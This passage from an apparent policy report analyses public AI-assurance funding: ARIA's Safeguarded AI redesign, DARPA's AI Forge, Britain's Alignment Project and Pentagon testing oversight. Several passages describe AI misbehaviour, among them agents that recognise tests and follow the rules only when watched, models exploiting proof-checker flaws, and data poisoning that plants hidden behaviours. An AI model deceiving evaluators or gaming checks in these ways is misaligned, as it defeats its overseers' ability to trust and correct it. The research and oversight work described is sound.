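The second change affected the applications. The first phase had nine research teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had planned a second phase, worth £8.4 million in ARIA's first call, to turn the best ideas into products, but had dropped it by June 2026.

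ARIA allowed the existing projects to finish and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains and begun working with industrial partners. Its work continues, but there is no longer a follow-on competition for it to enter.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that fast progress had disproved ARIA's assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA had intended its gatekeeper to be a safer way of offering such AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. Once companies were selling very capable models to almost anyone, a gatekeeper around the electricity grid could still protect the grid from its own AI controller, but could not keep powerful AI away from people who wanted to attack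 the grid.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society better able to withstand attacks and failures.

The political argument for cancelling is weaker than the one about commercial models. ARIA had hoped that a successful demonstration would help to create agreement, so the lack of agreement in 2026 was partly the problem the demonstration was meant to solve, and was not by itself a good reason to cancel it.

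Timing makes ARIA's position easier to defend. The original teams were due to deliver products or pilot projects at the end of 2027. Governments would then have needed time to study them, agree on rules and enforce those rules on companies already selling powerful AI. Verified security software can help its first user even if governments agree on nothing. ARIA gave up a small chance of a very large benefit for a better chance of a more limited one. That is reasonable if it thinks time is short, though slightly odd for an agency whose purpose is to fund high-risk research.

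### What the programme builds now

The new thesis starts from the fact that AI can produce code much faster than people can examine it. Ammann wants AI to produce proofs along with the code, so that a small, trusted program can check the proofs.

This works because finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them by multiplying. Similarly, an AI might search through millions of possible steps to find a proof, while the checker only has to confirm that each step in the finished proof follows the rules. The checker should reject a bad proof even if the AI that produced it is unreliable or malicious.

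Four strands of work support this:

- **Theory:** a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. ARIA has funded 22 projects on it.
- **Infrastructure:** a store for models and proofs in which many AI agents can work at once. It could refuse any change that arrives without a valid proof, much as a bank's database refuses a payment from an account that doesn't exist.
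- **Interaction:** tools that help people write specifications, find hidden assumptions and follow work that moves much faster than they do.
- **Social research:** ways for the people affected to influence the specifications, and for regulators to trust a proof that another organisation produced.

The interaction tools matter more as AI takes over the proofs, because most of the remaining risk is then in the specification, and a proof can't correct a bad one. Ammann accepts this, and describes specifications and assumptions as what people most need to understand and audit.

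By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling. Ammann writes that the £18 million moved to tooling. Adding the £14.2 million originally planned for software and interfaces, £5.4 million for the first applications and £22 million for cybersecurity gives £59.6 million, which exceeds the £59 million total even before the theory and social research are included. Some strands may have received less than planned, the sums may overlap, or ARIA may have added money. Funding clearly shifted from machine learning to tools, but the exact amount is uncertain.

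### The cybersecurity competition

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, with £20 million available and a first deadline of 1 July. It wanted three to six "blue teams" to build important software and prove that it was secure, and one independent red team to attack that software. Possible targets included the software that controls remote access to servers, systems that run AI models, and proof checkers. ARIA cited DARPA's earlier HACMS programme as evidence that proofs can protect real vehicles from hackers.

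The main obstacle to verification has been labour. According to the call, it took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person-year. A blue team of three with six weeks to build and verify something has about a third of a person-year, enough for about 120 lines at that rate. To finish 3,000 lines, it would have to work about 25 times faster. This is why ARIA required AI to be central to every proposal.

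The work runs in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, the blue teams build and verify a system against a stated specification and a description of the expected attacker.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it. It has been able to watch the system's development, so it doesn't start from nothing.
3. In the last week, the blue teams study the results and agree a new target with ARIA.

A short cycle limits the damage from a bad forecast. If a new commercial model makes a task easy in March, the team can choose a harder one in April instead of spending a year on an outdated milestone. DARPA's AI Forge also keeps commitments short, with one-year projects. However, progress is harder to judge if the target changes every eight weeks, because a team that fails could choose an easier target next and report a success. ARIA has to approve each target, but this helps only if it insists on difficult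 ones.

ARIA said it would judge the specification, the realism of the threats, the strength of the proof, the red team's results, the contribution of AI and the prospects for adoption, but it set no numerical pass mark like those in CLARA. This allows for very different projects but gives officials a lot of room to decide later what counts as success. The requirement to publish every specification and proof is a useful check, because experts outside the review can look for missing assumptions.

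ARIA is now funding eight projects from the competition, more than it first planned, with a total of £22 million, or an average of £2.75 million each. They range from ways of containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA describes them as a test of whether AI can help to prove the security of software and hardware that people use. Some of the teams may have applied after the July deadline, since ARIA kept the call open to blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect gives the next cut-off as 31 October 2026, although ARIA may decide to make no awards in a given round.

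ARIA expected its red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once, so eight projects could strain the testing. Unless ARIA has enlarged the red team or staggered the tests, the same number of people will have one week in each cycle to attack eight different systems. A rushed test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a system is secure. The projects were to start in September 2026, so the first cycle would still be under way in early October, and there are no results yet.

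### What ARIA gained and gave up

The new plan can produce useful results sooner. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading idea in 2025, might go into service while the programme is still running. Software is also easier to describe exactly than a city's traffic or a patient's body, so proofs about it cover more of what matters. The tools could help many other groups after the programme ends, whereas an £18 million team might have produced methods that commercial models soon overtook.

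The main loss is evidence about AI systems in physical settings. In the original plan, a learned controller would have run something like part of a power grid under a mathematical guarantee. DARPA set itself a similar problem with ANSR, where a proof has to hold in a setting with weather, sensors and people. A verified firewall is a much simpler case, and its success wouldn't show whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a survey drone. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools improve, and lists a further call in 2027 as an open question. A project that began then would have to finish within months unless ARIA extended the programme.

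ARIA also moved from seeking guarantees about how an AI behaves to seeking guarantees about what it makes. The checker can establish that a program written by an AI meets its specification, but this provides no evidence that the same AI will behave well when giving medical advice or managing other agents. ARIA increased its spending on assurance but narrowed the kind of assurance it funded.

Under the old plan, the machine-learning organisation would have approved the requirements for the software and interfaces in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in 2027, but ARIA cancelled the organisation before setting it up. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source tools among the problems the programme still has to solve. Research software often stops working within a few years if nobody maintains it, because the systems around it change.

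*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an outside analysis of the field, supports some of these doubts. It lists three barriers to wider use of proofs: missing tools, high cost and the failure of organisations to adopt verified code. It argues that AI will help with many of these, but that very large projects and organisational inertia may remain difficult for some time. ARIA's new plan addresses the first two barriers directly. For adoption, it offers advice, introductions to operators of critical infrastructure and possibly extra money.

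Many attacks would remain possible even if the programme succeeded completely. A proof that a server accepts only authorised users does not help if an employee gives a criminal the password. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone, without tricks such as phishing, account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. It puts the total cost at trillions of pounds a year, so even a third of that is a large enough target for a £59 million programme.

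### Dependence on AI companies

ARIA had excluded for-profit companies from hosting the £18 million project because it doubted their governance and security. It now relies on models sold by such companies, which set the prices and decide which requests the models refuse and when to withdraw them. ARIA expects blue teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles that could reach £1.4 million, about half of an average award, and much of it may go to AI companies and the firms that run their data centres.

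The proof checker limits how much the teams have to trust these suppliers. If one company's model becomes unavailable, a team can switch to another and check the new model's proofs with the same checker. ARIA's tools will be open source, so no supplier can withdraw them. In this respect, the teams' dependence is less risky than the army's would be if it used a company's model to fly its drone, because an unnoticed change to that model could alter the drone's behaviour.

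The protection is incomplete, however. AI also helps to write the specifications, and a checker will confirm that software meets a specification even if the specification is bad. A capable model searching for proofs may also find and exploit a flaw in the checker to "prove" something false, which is why ARIA wants teams to verify proof checkers too. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of the tools depends on how reliable and aligned the models are, and asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. The original plan used boxed AI and so required weaker assumptions about the models.

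Dalrymple also expects AI companies to rely on ARIA's tools and examples to train new models. He thinks this is good for everyone, because models that are better at proofs make the tools more valuable, and a checker gives a training signal that is hard to cheat. His argument is plausible, but it means that money moved from capability to assurance may still improve the leading companies' capabilities. Better reasoning about software also helps people who want to attack it. Whether defenders gain more depends on how quickly they install the verified software, which ARIA can encourage but not control.

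Some critics object to ARIA's links with American technology firms more generally. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the agency had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture-capital projects, some of which had set up British subsidiaries days or weeks before their awards. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned how this met ARIA's legal duty to benefit Britain. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in Britain and that its contracts protect the benefits of the rest. This criticism did not concern the change to Safeguarded AI, whose cybersecurity call normally requires most of the work to take place in Britain. But a British team can meet that requirement while depending on an American model for nearly all its proofs, because the rule is based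 on where researchers work and spend their budgets.

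## How do governments fund assurance of models that companies own?

DARPA could require ANSR's teams to hand over their source code because it was paying for the work. It has no such right over the most capable AI models, which companies built with their own money. A public programme that studies these models needs the companies to provide access and computing power, and then to adopt the results.

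The access a research team needs depends on the question it is studying. Anyone with an account can send a model prompts and record the answers. Researchers usually have to see the model's internal activity to learn why it gave an answer, and they may have to retrain it to test whether different training would prevent a fault. Companies tightly restrict this deeper access, partly because a rival with the model's parameters could copy it. Researchers can study open models instead, but their findings may not hold for stronger closed ones.

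The American government gets access to companies' models through voluntary agreements, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has signed with several developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some of the models were unreleased, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards. These versions are useful because an ordinary model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out. NIST describes the evaluators as coming from across government, so the agreements don't help university laboratories.

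AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with CAISI, is meant to give university researchers access to leading models and large amounts of computing power.

### From a workshop to a one-year project

In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on the problems that most needed research. DARPA also consulted people who wrote the AI Action Plan, and on 1 June it published 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026), issued the same day, gave universities three weeks to describe their expertise. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

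GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, by the company that runs the programme's website, sets out how a project wins money:

1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. A governing council invites some of the teams to a pitch day.
3. The teams present their ideas, and the council makes the final selection.
4. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the scheme, negotiates a subcontract with each winner.
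5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

A large university may have a dozen groups with good ideas, but it can submit only one abstract, so it has to choose between them before the council sees any.

DARPA's June notice mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million. The cap covers labour and overheads, while teams estimate their computing needs separately. If overheads take a third, a team has $1 million left, enough for perhaps five researchers at $200,000 each. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a St Kitts Nevis Observer article reprinting a department statement, puts AI Forge at $40 million over an unstated period. That would pay for 26 projects at the cap if all of it went to research teams. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year.

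There appears to be no public list of first-cycle winners. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The site may be out of date, or Riverside Research may still be negotiating with teams the council has chosen.

### What the interpretability and robustness challenges ask for

Many interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose a model that plans drone flights has an internal pattern that is active whenever it rates a street as safe. Researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the ratings change. If they don't, the pattern is correlated with the ratings but doesn't cause them. DARPA wants causal tests like this to work on large models and to predict how a model will behave under stress. These tests require access to the model's internals. In the first cycle, however, teams get either cloud computing or model credits, and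 the credits may only let them send prompts.

Another challenge is to trace an AI agent's failure to a cause many steps earlier when investigators can't see inside the model. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts for the army's drones mistakenly buys 10,000 propellers at step 60. Investigators could restart it from copies saved at earlier steps. If the order goes wrong in 5% of restarts from just before step 12 and 90% of restarts from just after it, something at step 12 probably caused the failure. This method works only while the company keeps that version of the model available.

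DARPA also wants software that explains models automatically, since experts can't examine every new model by hand. It warns that such software may produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model did, so teams have to verify the explanations.

The control challenges seek ways to keep AI systems within the limits their operators set, and to correct them when they stray.

The robustness challenges start with training data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to vouch for everything in a data set collected from the internet, and notes that a small, fixed number of malicious files can plant a hidden behaviour however large the data set is. It therefore wants methods that limit the harm bad files can do. One known method is to divide the data into 1,000 groups, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Fifty bad files can affect at most 50 models, so if the vote is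 600 for "truck" and 400 for "bus", they can only narrow it to 550 to 450, and the answer is still "truck". But nobody can afford to train 1,000 copies of a leading commercial model, so researchers need a cheaper way to limit the harm, and they may need a company's help to test it at full scale.

DARPA also asks for defences against attackers that learn from each attempt, including AI systems that could send thousands of probes a second. It wants teams to test their defences against such attackers. GARD's rule against developing new attacks made this testing difficult.

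In one robustness challenge, DARPA has decided in favour of capability. The challenge concerns models that keep learning during a mission, which lets an enemy corrupt them gradually through the data they receive. DARPA holds that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. It doesn't invite them to conclude that some military systems shouldn't learn in the field at all, though a team might reasonably do so.

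### Tests that predict behaviour in use

DARPA argues that today's fixed tests do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in the real world, partly because a capable agent may detect that it is being tested. Suppose the agent that orders spare parts exceeds its spending authority on 5% of orders when it treats the task as real, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and follows the rules in all of those. Evaluators will see violations in only 0.2 × 5% = 1% of tests, a fifth of the true rate.

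A clean record is misleading if the agent recognises some of the tests. After 300 tests without a violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate. If the agent mistook only 60 of those tests for real orders, the bound should be 5%. Evaluators can't make this correction unless they can estimate how often the agent recognises a test.

In the challenge on predictive evaluation, DARPA wants evaluators to intervene during a test instead of only watching. They might cut off the supplier's database halfway through an order or send conflicting instructions from two officers. DARPA also wants realistic simulations, red teams that look for deception, and estimates of rare but catastrophic failures. The results would go into an assurance case along with evidence from monitoring and interpretability.

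CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that military systems also have to cope with deception and rapid change. An evaluator who disrupts the supplier's database is testing a disruption chosen in advance, and an enemy may choose a different one.

The most direct way to check a prediction is to compare it with what the agent later does in use. Companies and military units own the records of that use, so a university team with access to a model may still be unable to find out whether its test works. AIQ's teams avoid this problem by predicting results on existing tests.

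### A fourth strand and a renamed centre

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle under four headings, the fourth being AI assurance, and attributes them to a DARPA report. DARPA's own programme page still lists three strands. DARPA has most likely adopted AI assurance as a fourth strand for the second cycle but not updated its page.

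Much of the new strand seems to come from the old ones. One of its two challenges, verifying scientific results from AI that surpasses human experts, was previously part of interpretability. The other, justifying trust in a system as conditions change, overlaps with predictive evaluation, which was part of control. The new strand is therefore weak evidence that DARPA has moved money towards assurance, especially as nearly all of AI Forge was already assurance in the sense used here.

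NIST now officially calls the federal centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although DARPA's programme page still uses the old name.

The centre's condition is a bigger problem for AI Forge. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House may alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while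 others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If the centre still keeps its evaluations private, university teams will have less to compare their own results with.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, ARIA, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, Microsoft had also joined and the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund is similar in size to AI Forge.

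Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and Amazon offered computing credits. Outside experts advised the institute on which projects to fund, and in February 2026 it announced about 60 projects in eight countries. If those projects use the whole £27 million, they will receive about £450,000 each on average. AI Forge accepts only American universities and military academies, and its lead researchers must be citizens or permanent residents, so fewer researchers are eligible.

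Companies helped to choose the problems in AI Forge, while in Britain they mainly contribute money and computing power. OpenAI said that its contribution would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not affect how the institute chose projects. Even so, an institute that gets about a fifth of a fund from one company, and hopes for more, has some reason to avoid embarrassing that company.

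### Should companies help to set the agenda?

The companies at the January workshop build the kind of models that AI Forge will study. DARPA tells them that taking part will raise their standing in national security and let them help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI. A company that influences how its products are tested has a reason to prefer tests those products can pass.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written before AI Forge began, argues that AI technologists have already replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives to speed up military adoption. It calls for large general-purpose models to meet the same kind of assurance frameworks and risk thresholds as other defence systems. This criticism partly applies to AI Forge, which promises "justified confidence" but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate for any use.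 However, DARPA wants its robustness tests to follow established ideas from cybersecurity, such as repeatability, and to produce evidence that certification officials can audit.

There are good reasons to involve the companies, which have seen failures that outsiders haven't and will have to install many of the fixes. DARPA hypothesizes that research on problems that companies don't compete over will lead industry and government to adopt AI innovations sooner. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a 2025 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommended much the same design, with defined priorities, a research consortium and flexible funding. The published challenges include some that companies may find uncomfortable, such as tracing an agent's failures without access to its internals. So the companies do not seem to have kept difficult subjects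 off the list, although outsiders can't know what the workshop left out.

The companies' role in choosing AI Forge projects is less clear. DARPA said a forum of universities, companies and officials would "fund, guide, and manage" the research. GovSignals describes the governing council's job but not its members. If companies have seats, one of them could vote on a proposal to look for faults in its own model. DARPA barred comparable conflicts of interest in ANSR and GARD, but AI Forge appears to have no similar public rule for companies. AI Forge could exclude a company from any decision about a project that tests its models, and publish who took part in each decision.

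DARPA also warned universities that companies' national security representatives might see the universities' responses to the June notice. It wants the projects' results to be open source, so companies will be able to use them for free. That is a reasonable exchange if companies adopt the methods, but a company could also take the parts that improve its product and ignore a test that makes the product look unsafe.

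### Is one year long enough?

A year is short for basic research. A team that needs three months to hire people has nine left, and the lead researcher is only required to spend a fifth of their time on the project. A team could build a test environment or a set of attacks in that time, but probably couldn't develop a theory of why networks fail unless it had most of the theory before applying. The one-year limit may lead teams to propose extensions of existing work, even though DARPA asks for bold ideas.

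The argument for short projects, as for ARIA's eight-week cycles, is that commercial models may soon overtake the work. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. Teams that lose may apply again in a later cycle if their idea fits the revised challenges.

Revising the list can also leave teams with no obvious way to fund further work. DARPA's first list had 15 challenges, and the second, months later, had nine, so a team that wins money in one cycle may find that its subject has been dropped before it finishes. The problem would be smaller if DARPA kept some challenges for several years and let successful teams extend their projects.

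Slow contracting also does more harm when projects are short. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. At a pitch day on AI and biotechnology in December 2024, DARPA itself chose 42 of 77 presenters and showed that it could sign agreements the same day. Twenty-nine of the winners were new to the agency. AI Forge also uses a pitch day, but Riverside Research still has to negotiate with each university afterwards.

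### What would count as success?

Neither AI Forge nor the Alignment Project appears to have published success criteria as precise as those of conventional DARPA programmes. CLARA, for example, has a limit on its error rate, and AIQ's teams must predict test results to within 5%. DARPA says that success for AI Forge will include new techniques, shared tools, common standards, credible benchmarks and a lasting partnership between government and companies, but it gives no quantities or dates for these. The Alignment Project has a detailed list of research questions but no public numerical target for the fund as a whole.

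Loose criteria make sense for a fund with 60 projects in different fields, since a single number couldn't describe both a theorem and an experiment. They are harder to defend for individual challenges. For predictive evaluation, DARPA could ask a team to predict the failure rates of 20 AI systems in use, giving a range for each that the team is 90% confident contains the true rate. If the pass mark is 16 correct ranges, a team whose ranges are right 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of passing. An overconfident team whose ranges are right only 60% of the time has about a 5% chance. DARPA would also have to limit the width of the ranges, because a range of 0 to 100% is always correct. One team could hardly observe 20 systems in a year, so several teams would probably have to share their records.

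## Does assurance research reach systems in use?

A research programme usually ends with a tool, a paper or a demonstration, none of which by itself makes a drone in an army unit safer. "Transition" means moving research results into a later programme, a product or a system in service, and it takes money and people that a research agency doesn't control. Suppose an ANSR team finishes a monitor that keeps the survey drone away from walls. Whoever buys the army's drones has to find money for it, often years ahead. The manufacturer has to fit it into its own software, and somebody has to maintain it after the researchers have moved on. A tester also has to accept the team's proof as evidence, because the army gains little from the proof if the tester still wants 3,000 clean flights.

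New capabilities have an advantage in getting into use, because soldiers can see for themselves that new camera software finds more trucks. Evidence about safety is mostly useful to people whose job is to question whether a drone is safe. Whether assurance research reaches systems in use therefore depends on rules that require this review and on having enough people to do it.

### What GAO found at DARPA

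GAO, Congress's auditor, accepted in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) that DARPA had had some success with transition since 2010. But GAO couldn't say how common success was among DARPA's 150 completed programmes, because DARPA defined and assessed outcomes inconsistently.

GAO urged DARPA to focus on four factors that contribute to success, train its managers better in transition and share technical data more widely, according to Defense One's *GAO* (2015). ExecutiveGov reported that the four factors included demand for the technology from the military or industry, and active work with organisations that might adopt it. In an explanation quoted by Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), GAO attributed the "valley of death" between research and use to buyers wanting more mature technology than researchers are willing to produce.

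These findings are plausible but not very strong. Good technology attracts demand, so demand may be partly a sign that a project was going to succeed anyway. The review is also 11 years old and covers all of DARPA's research, of which AI assurance was at most a small part. Still, it suggests a particular problem for assurance, since demand for evidence comes largely from rules that officials can change. In 2026 GAO was still calling for better management of technology investments in the part of the Pentagon that includes DARPA.

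### HACMS and the helicopter

The best precedent for moving assurance from research into use is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012 and aimed to build vehicle software that hackers could not take over. The programme used two aircraft, as Fisher describes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter with open-source software, which all of them could examine. Boeing then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter whose software only Boeing's engineers could see. Working with Boeing gave HACMS a partner with a real aircraft from the start, which GAO later recommended.

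According to DARPA (2025), the researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They also divided the software into compartments, with a formally verified operating-system core to control what could pass between them. A fault in the camera software, for example, should then stay in the camera's compartment.

Professional hackers served as the red team. At the start of the programme, they could take over the quadcopter. In later tests, DARPA let them start inside one of the helicopter's less critical software compartments. They could damage the software there but could not reach the flight controls. In the final test, they attacked the helicopter in flight with two pilots on board, and failed again. The pilots noticed no difference from the ordinary software.

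This is unusually good evidence. According to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, the hackers had full access to the system for months, so the result did not depend on keeping the defences secret. The proofs also cover attacks the red team never thought of, as long as those attacks fall within the specification. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on how many people have tried. The proofs cover only software, so they would not stop an enemy from jamming the helicopter's radio or sending it false satellite signals.

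The methods have since spread, though slowly. DARPA made the tools public and reports that parts of the government and the defence and commercial industries have adopted them. The Army has tested formal methods on a Polaris MRZR, the kind of off-road vehicle that HRL used in Assured Autonomy. According to DARPA, the Air Force plans to use them in its programme for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, but that plan came 13 years after HACMS began.

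One likely reason for the delay is that formal methods take more time and effort at the start of a project. A supporter quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* argues that slightly more time at the start practically eliminates debugging later. That may be true for new software, but the Pentagon owns a lot of old software that somebody would have to rewrite. Whoever puts in the extra time may also have changed jobs before the savings arrive. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* shows the agency still promoting the methods to the rest of the military, which suggests that many programmes don't use them yet.

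### Why learned components are harder

The HACMS researchers could state their main requirements exactly. For example, "The camera software must never write to the flight controller's memory" has the same meaning in any location or weather. Engineers can also prove ordinary code correct piece by piece, so changing one piece leaves most of the other proofs intact.

A network that recognises vehicles has neither advantage. It has no complete specification, and engineers usually can't divide its numbers into parts with separate jobs. Retraining may change all the numbers, so engineers then have to recheck any earlier proof. Testing doesn't easily make up for these problems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

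The HACMS approach can still protect the software around a network. If engineers put the survey drone's vision network in its own compartment, a hacker who corrupts the network can't use it to rewrite the flight controller or to switch off a run-time monitor in another compartment. But the compartments can't protect the drone from the network's own mistakes, such as failing to detect a crane.

### The rules that create demand

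In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012 and is meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive requires testing of a weapon's hardware and software, training in what the weapon can and can't do, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A team that can show how a weapon will behave in unfamiliar conditions can therefore help the officials who apply the directive, though the directive doesn't cover drones that carry only cameras.

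On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, concerned that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force. The update could also create more work for assurance researchers if it adopts the wider definition of an autonomous weapon proposed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which would include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

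Officials can also change the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is a policy rather than a statute. The board that Hegseth set up in his January strategy can waive any requirement that isn't statutory. Congress has not prevented waivers, but it now requires notice of them. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days about any waiver issued under the directive, and give the reasons and expected duration.

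Two further Department of Defense documents give testers guidance on AI. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which engineers do while designing a system. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. The second document is a manual that assigns responsibilities and sets procedures, so it should create more demand for assurance research than a guidebook. It took effect in December 2024, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed it since.

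Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It sets out how military teams should apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI at every stage, from planning through testing to use. Like the American directive, it is a ministry's own policy.

The Pentagon has treated AI-written code as "unverified input" since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Its rule requires people to review and approve AI-made changes to code that matters for safety or security, and requires developers to record, in a package of evidence about the software, which models they used. The rule does not require proofs, but tools like those ARIA is funding could save reviewers a lot of time.

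### How closely projects follow the rules

A rule creates little demand if project teams can ignore it. In October 2026, GAO reported on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon, including some that identify targets. It asked about a 2021 memo that set six tenets for responsible AI, among them verification and real-time monitoring. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But officials on four projects said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

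Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answer about monitoring is still discouraging for assurance researchers, because continual and run-time assurance both depend on monitoring.

The Pentagon also has few people to help project teams. Its responsible AI division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the division as the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022.

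### Cuts at the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, issued the operational test manual for AI. Congress created the office in 1983 to give itself and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the tests, and the office approves their test plans for major weapons and assesses the results.

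On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end all contractor support. He described much of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million a year to run, according to CBS News.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows what happened to the civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
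|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's overall figure of 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians. The cut was severe by any of these counts, but the table shows a partial recovery. Cyber assessment is almost back to its earlier size, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts.

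The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because the office lacked staff. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, some in fields they did not know well. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

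These are effects on the office's ability to find problems. GAO did not report that a faulty weapon had reached troops because of the cuts, though such a fault might take years to discover. Some of GAO's evidence comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. Former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the services would still run their own tests.

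New AI systems may be more exposed than these totals suggest. The Pentagon often buys new technology through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programmes. Staff worried that the services might use the fast route to avoid operational tests.

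Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. On 30 July 2026, it removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and POGO, a group that monitors government, published copies. The reports describe how weapons performed and where they failed, so they help researchers learn which problems military testers have.

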